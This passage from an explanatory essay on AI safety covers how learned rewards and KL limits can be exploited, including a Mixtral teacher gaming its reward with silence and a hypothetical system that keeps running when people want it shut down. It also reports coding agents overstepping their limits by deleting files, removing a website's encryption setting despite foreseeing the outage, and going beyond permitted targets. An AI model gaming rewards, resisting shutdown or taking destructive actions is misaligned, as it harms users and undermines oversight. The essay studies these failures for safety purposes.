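Gallego also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. For Claude, the evidence comes mainly from the boat race, where the agent began going the right way until its reflections led it to go the wrong way. This change was a mistake even by the visible reward, which fell from 10 to −5. Gemini's median score in the supervisor world was as good with rewards alone as with warnings.

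The warnings were unusually good because they came immediately and never missed a danger. When Gallego added false alarms on half of the safe steps, the hidden scores fell by only 15% on average. In the supervisor world, however, false alarms on 20% of safe steps sent the agent back to the short path. Missed dangers would matter more when an action is fatal. The agent also has to do something dangerous before it gets a warning.

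### When people's judgements become the reward

In both studies, agents learned to avoid what their feedback penalised, which was not always what the designer feared. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how an obvious remedy, building the reward from people's judgements, can go badly wrong. In this method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program looks for a reward function that explains the choices.

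People judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. A clip that ends with the agent holding a key looks good because the key will open a door. The usual method assumes that people count only the rewards within the clip, so it assigns a reward to holding the key. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the reward this method learns for each state equals the state's value, apart from a constant.

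The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a middle state, which has a reward of −1 but leads to a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and has to wait a long time for another chance.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and a full cycle takes 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 per cycle, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the middle state 5 instead of −1. Going round appears to earn 105 per cycle, or 1.05 per step, while staying in the middle state appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and really earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any learned reward above about 1.01 for the middle state, which is only about 1% of the goal's reward, would have the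 same effect.

The example is so sensitive because the agent can't return to the goal often and can stay for any length of time in a state that is valuable only because of where it leads. Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in an agent that learned the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from people's judgements. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

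Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the AI's learned reward counts each short success, it could repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient would provide no further rewards. A system rewarded for each step towards shutting down could likewise keep running when people want it to shut down.

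Learned rewards for caution could have a similar flaw. People watching an agent on the ledge would probably prefer clips in which it moves away from the drop, because a fall is then less likely. A reward learned from those choices could reward the agent simply for standing away from the drop, so it might never cross. Marklund and colleagues prove their main result only for the three-state example and leave a more general theorem to future work. The Atari agent suggests that the problem also occurs outside such examples.

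### Staying close to a predictive model

If rewards are unreliable, developers can also limit how far reinforcement learning changes a model. They usually do this by penalising the model for moving away from the original, which learned only to predict human text. They hope the trained model then won't do anything that people would almost never do. Similarly, keeping the self-play driver close to a model that imitated human driving reduced its collisions.

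The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a complete episode, $\pi(x)$ is its probability under the trained policy, and $\beta(x)$ is its probability under the original model. If $\beta$ gives an episode a probability of exactly zero, any policy that might produce it has infinite KL divergence from $\beta$. When $\beta$ is the human policy itself, any finite limit on the KL divergence therefore rules out everything people never do.

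Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that $\beta$ is only a prediction of what people would do. In a new situation, a sensible predictor doesn't know enough to rule out behaviour that people would avoid. Suppose it gives some behaviour a probability of 1 in 22,000. A policy that always behaves this way, and otherwise follows $\beta$, has a KL divergence from $\beta$ of ln 22,000, or about 10. A limit of 10 for the whole episode therefore allows this behaviour, even if no person would ever do it.

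Simple behaviour is especially hard to rule out, because a good predictor gives more weight to simple explanations. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised predictor, there is always a policy that waits for an unprecedented event and then pursues reward almost perfectly. How far this policy must diverge from the predictor depends on how briefly the event and the goal can be described. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly.

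One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and another, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, with more positive-sounding replies earning more. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher could diverge from the original Mixtral by a total of either 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens.

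The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and each silent exchange earned another 0.5 in reward. The teacher used most of its allowance in the first few exchanges, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the original model also predicted more silence. With an allowance of 20, the teacher changed its line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the trained teacher 85% of the time at an allowance of 10 and 89% at 20.

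Longer conversations with the same total allowance did not make silence less common. So a small average divergence per token is not reassuring, because an agent can concentrate its divergence in the few places where it most affects what follows. A single fatal command would also take up very few tokens.

Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and they acknowledge that their theorem applies to a predictor that no computer can run. The experiment confirms that an agent can exploit a simple behaviour its predictor fails to rule out, but it doesn't show that an agent would do this to cause a disaster. The driving result doesn't contradict their findings, because those scenes lasted nine seconds and contained familiar traffic.

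Their alternative is to stay close to the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. That imitator keeps every model of human behaviour that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks its human demonstrator for help.

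If the true human policy is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than a person would. A limit on the agent's distance from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on its distance from the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the method would also keep an agent from taking useful actions that no person would think of.

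### Irreversible steps in real software

In software, a fatal action is one that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's work beyond recovery. An ordinary request such as "clean the folder" can lead to such a deletion.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to try destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. To train this behaviour away, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. According to OwnYourAI, which reproduces the company's results, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for the previous Codex model to 0.88. Like the reward, the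 test was based on whether the model preserved users' edits, so the score gives less information about kinds of damage that the training did not cover.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did, though a result of zero does not rule out rare failures. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a larger test of more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, in which Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both tests compare finished models, which differ in too many ways to show which part of the training made the difference.

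Other tests examine the damage itself. *SABER* (2026) judges coding agents by the commands they ran and the state of the project afterwards, and finds that refusing unsafe requests is not enough to make an agent safe. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives agents harmless tasks with some detail left unspecified, so that a capable agent may end up doing damage that nobody asked for. A hidden program then checks whether the damage occurred, like the hidden score in the gridworlds, but here the agent runs real commands.

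An agent can also predict the damage and cause it anyway. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents on 365 tasks in which a user may wrongly accuse them of a mistake. One agent worked out that deleting a setting would disable a website's encrypted connections and that no replacement certificate was available. It still deleted the setting, and the site went down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were out of bounds. These agents lacked a strong enough tendency to act on their knowledge of the danger.

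Engineers can also make the actions less dangerous. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) recommends that agents read a file before overwriting it, that the system save checkpoints it can restore, and that a person approve sensitive operations. With a checkpoint, a deletion is no longer fatal, whatever the agent has learned. But an agent trained only with checkpoints may lose nothing when it deletes the wrong file, so it may have no reason to learn to be careful when there is no checkpoint.
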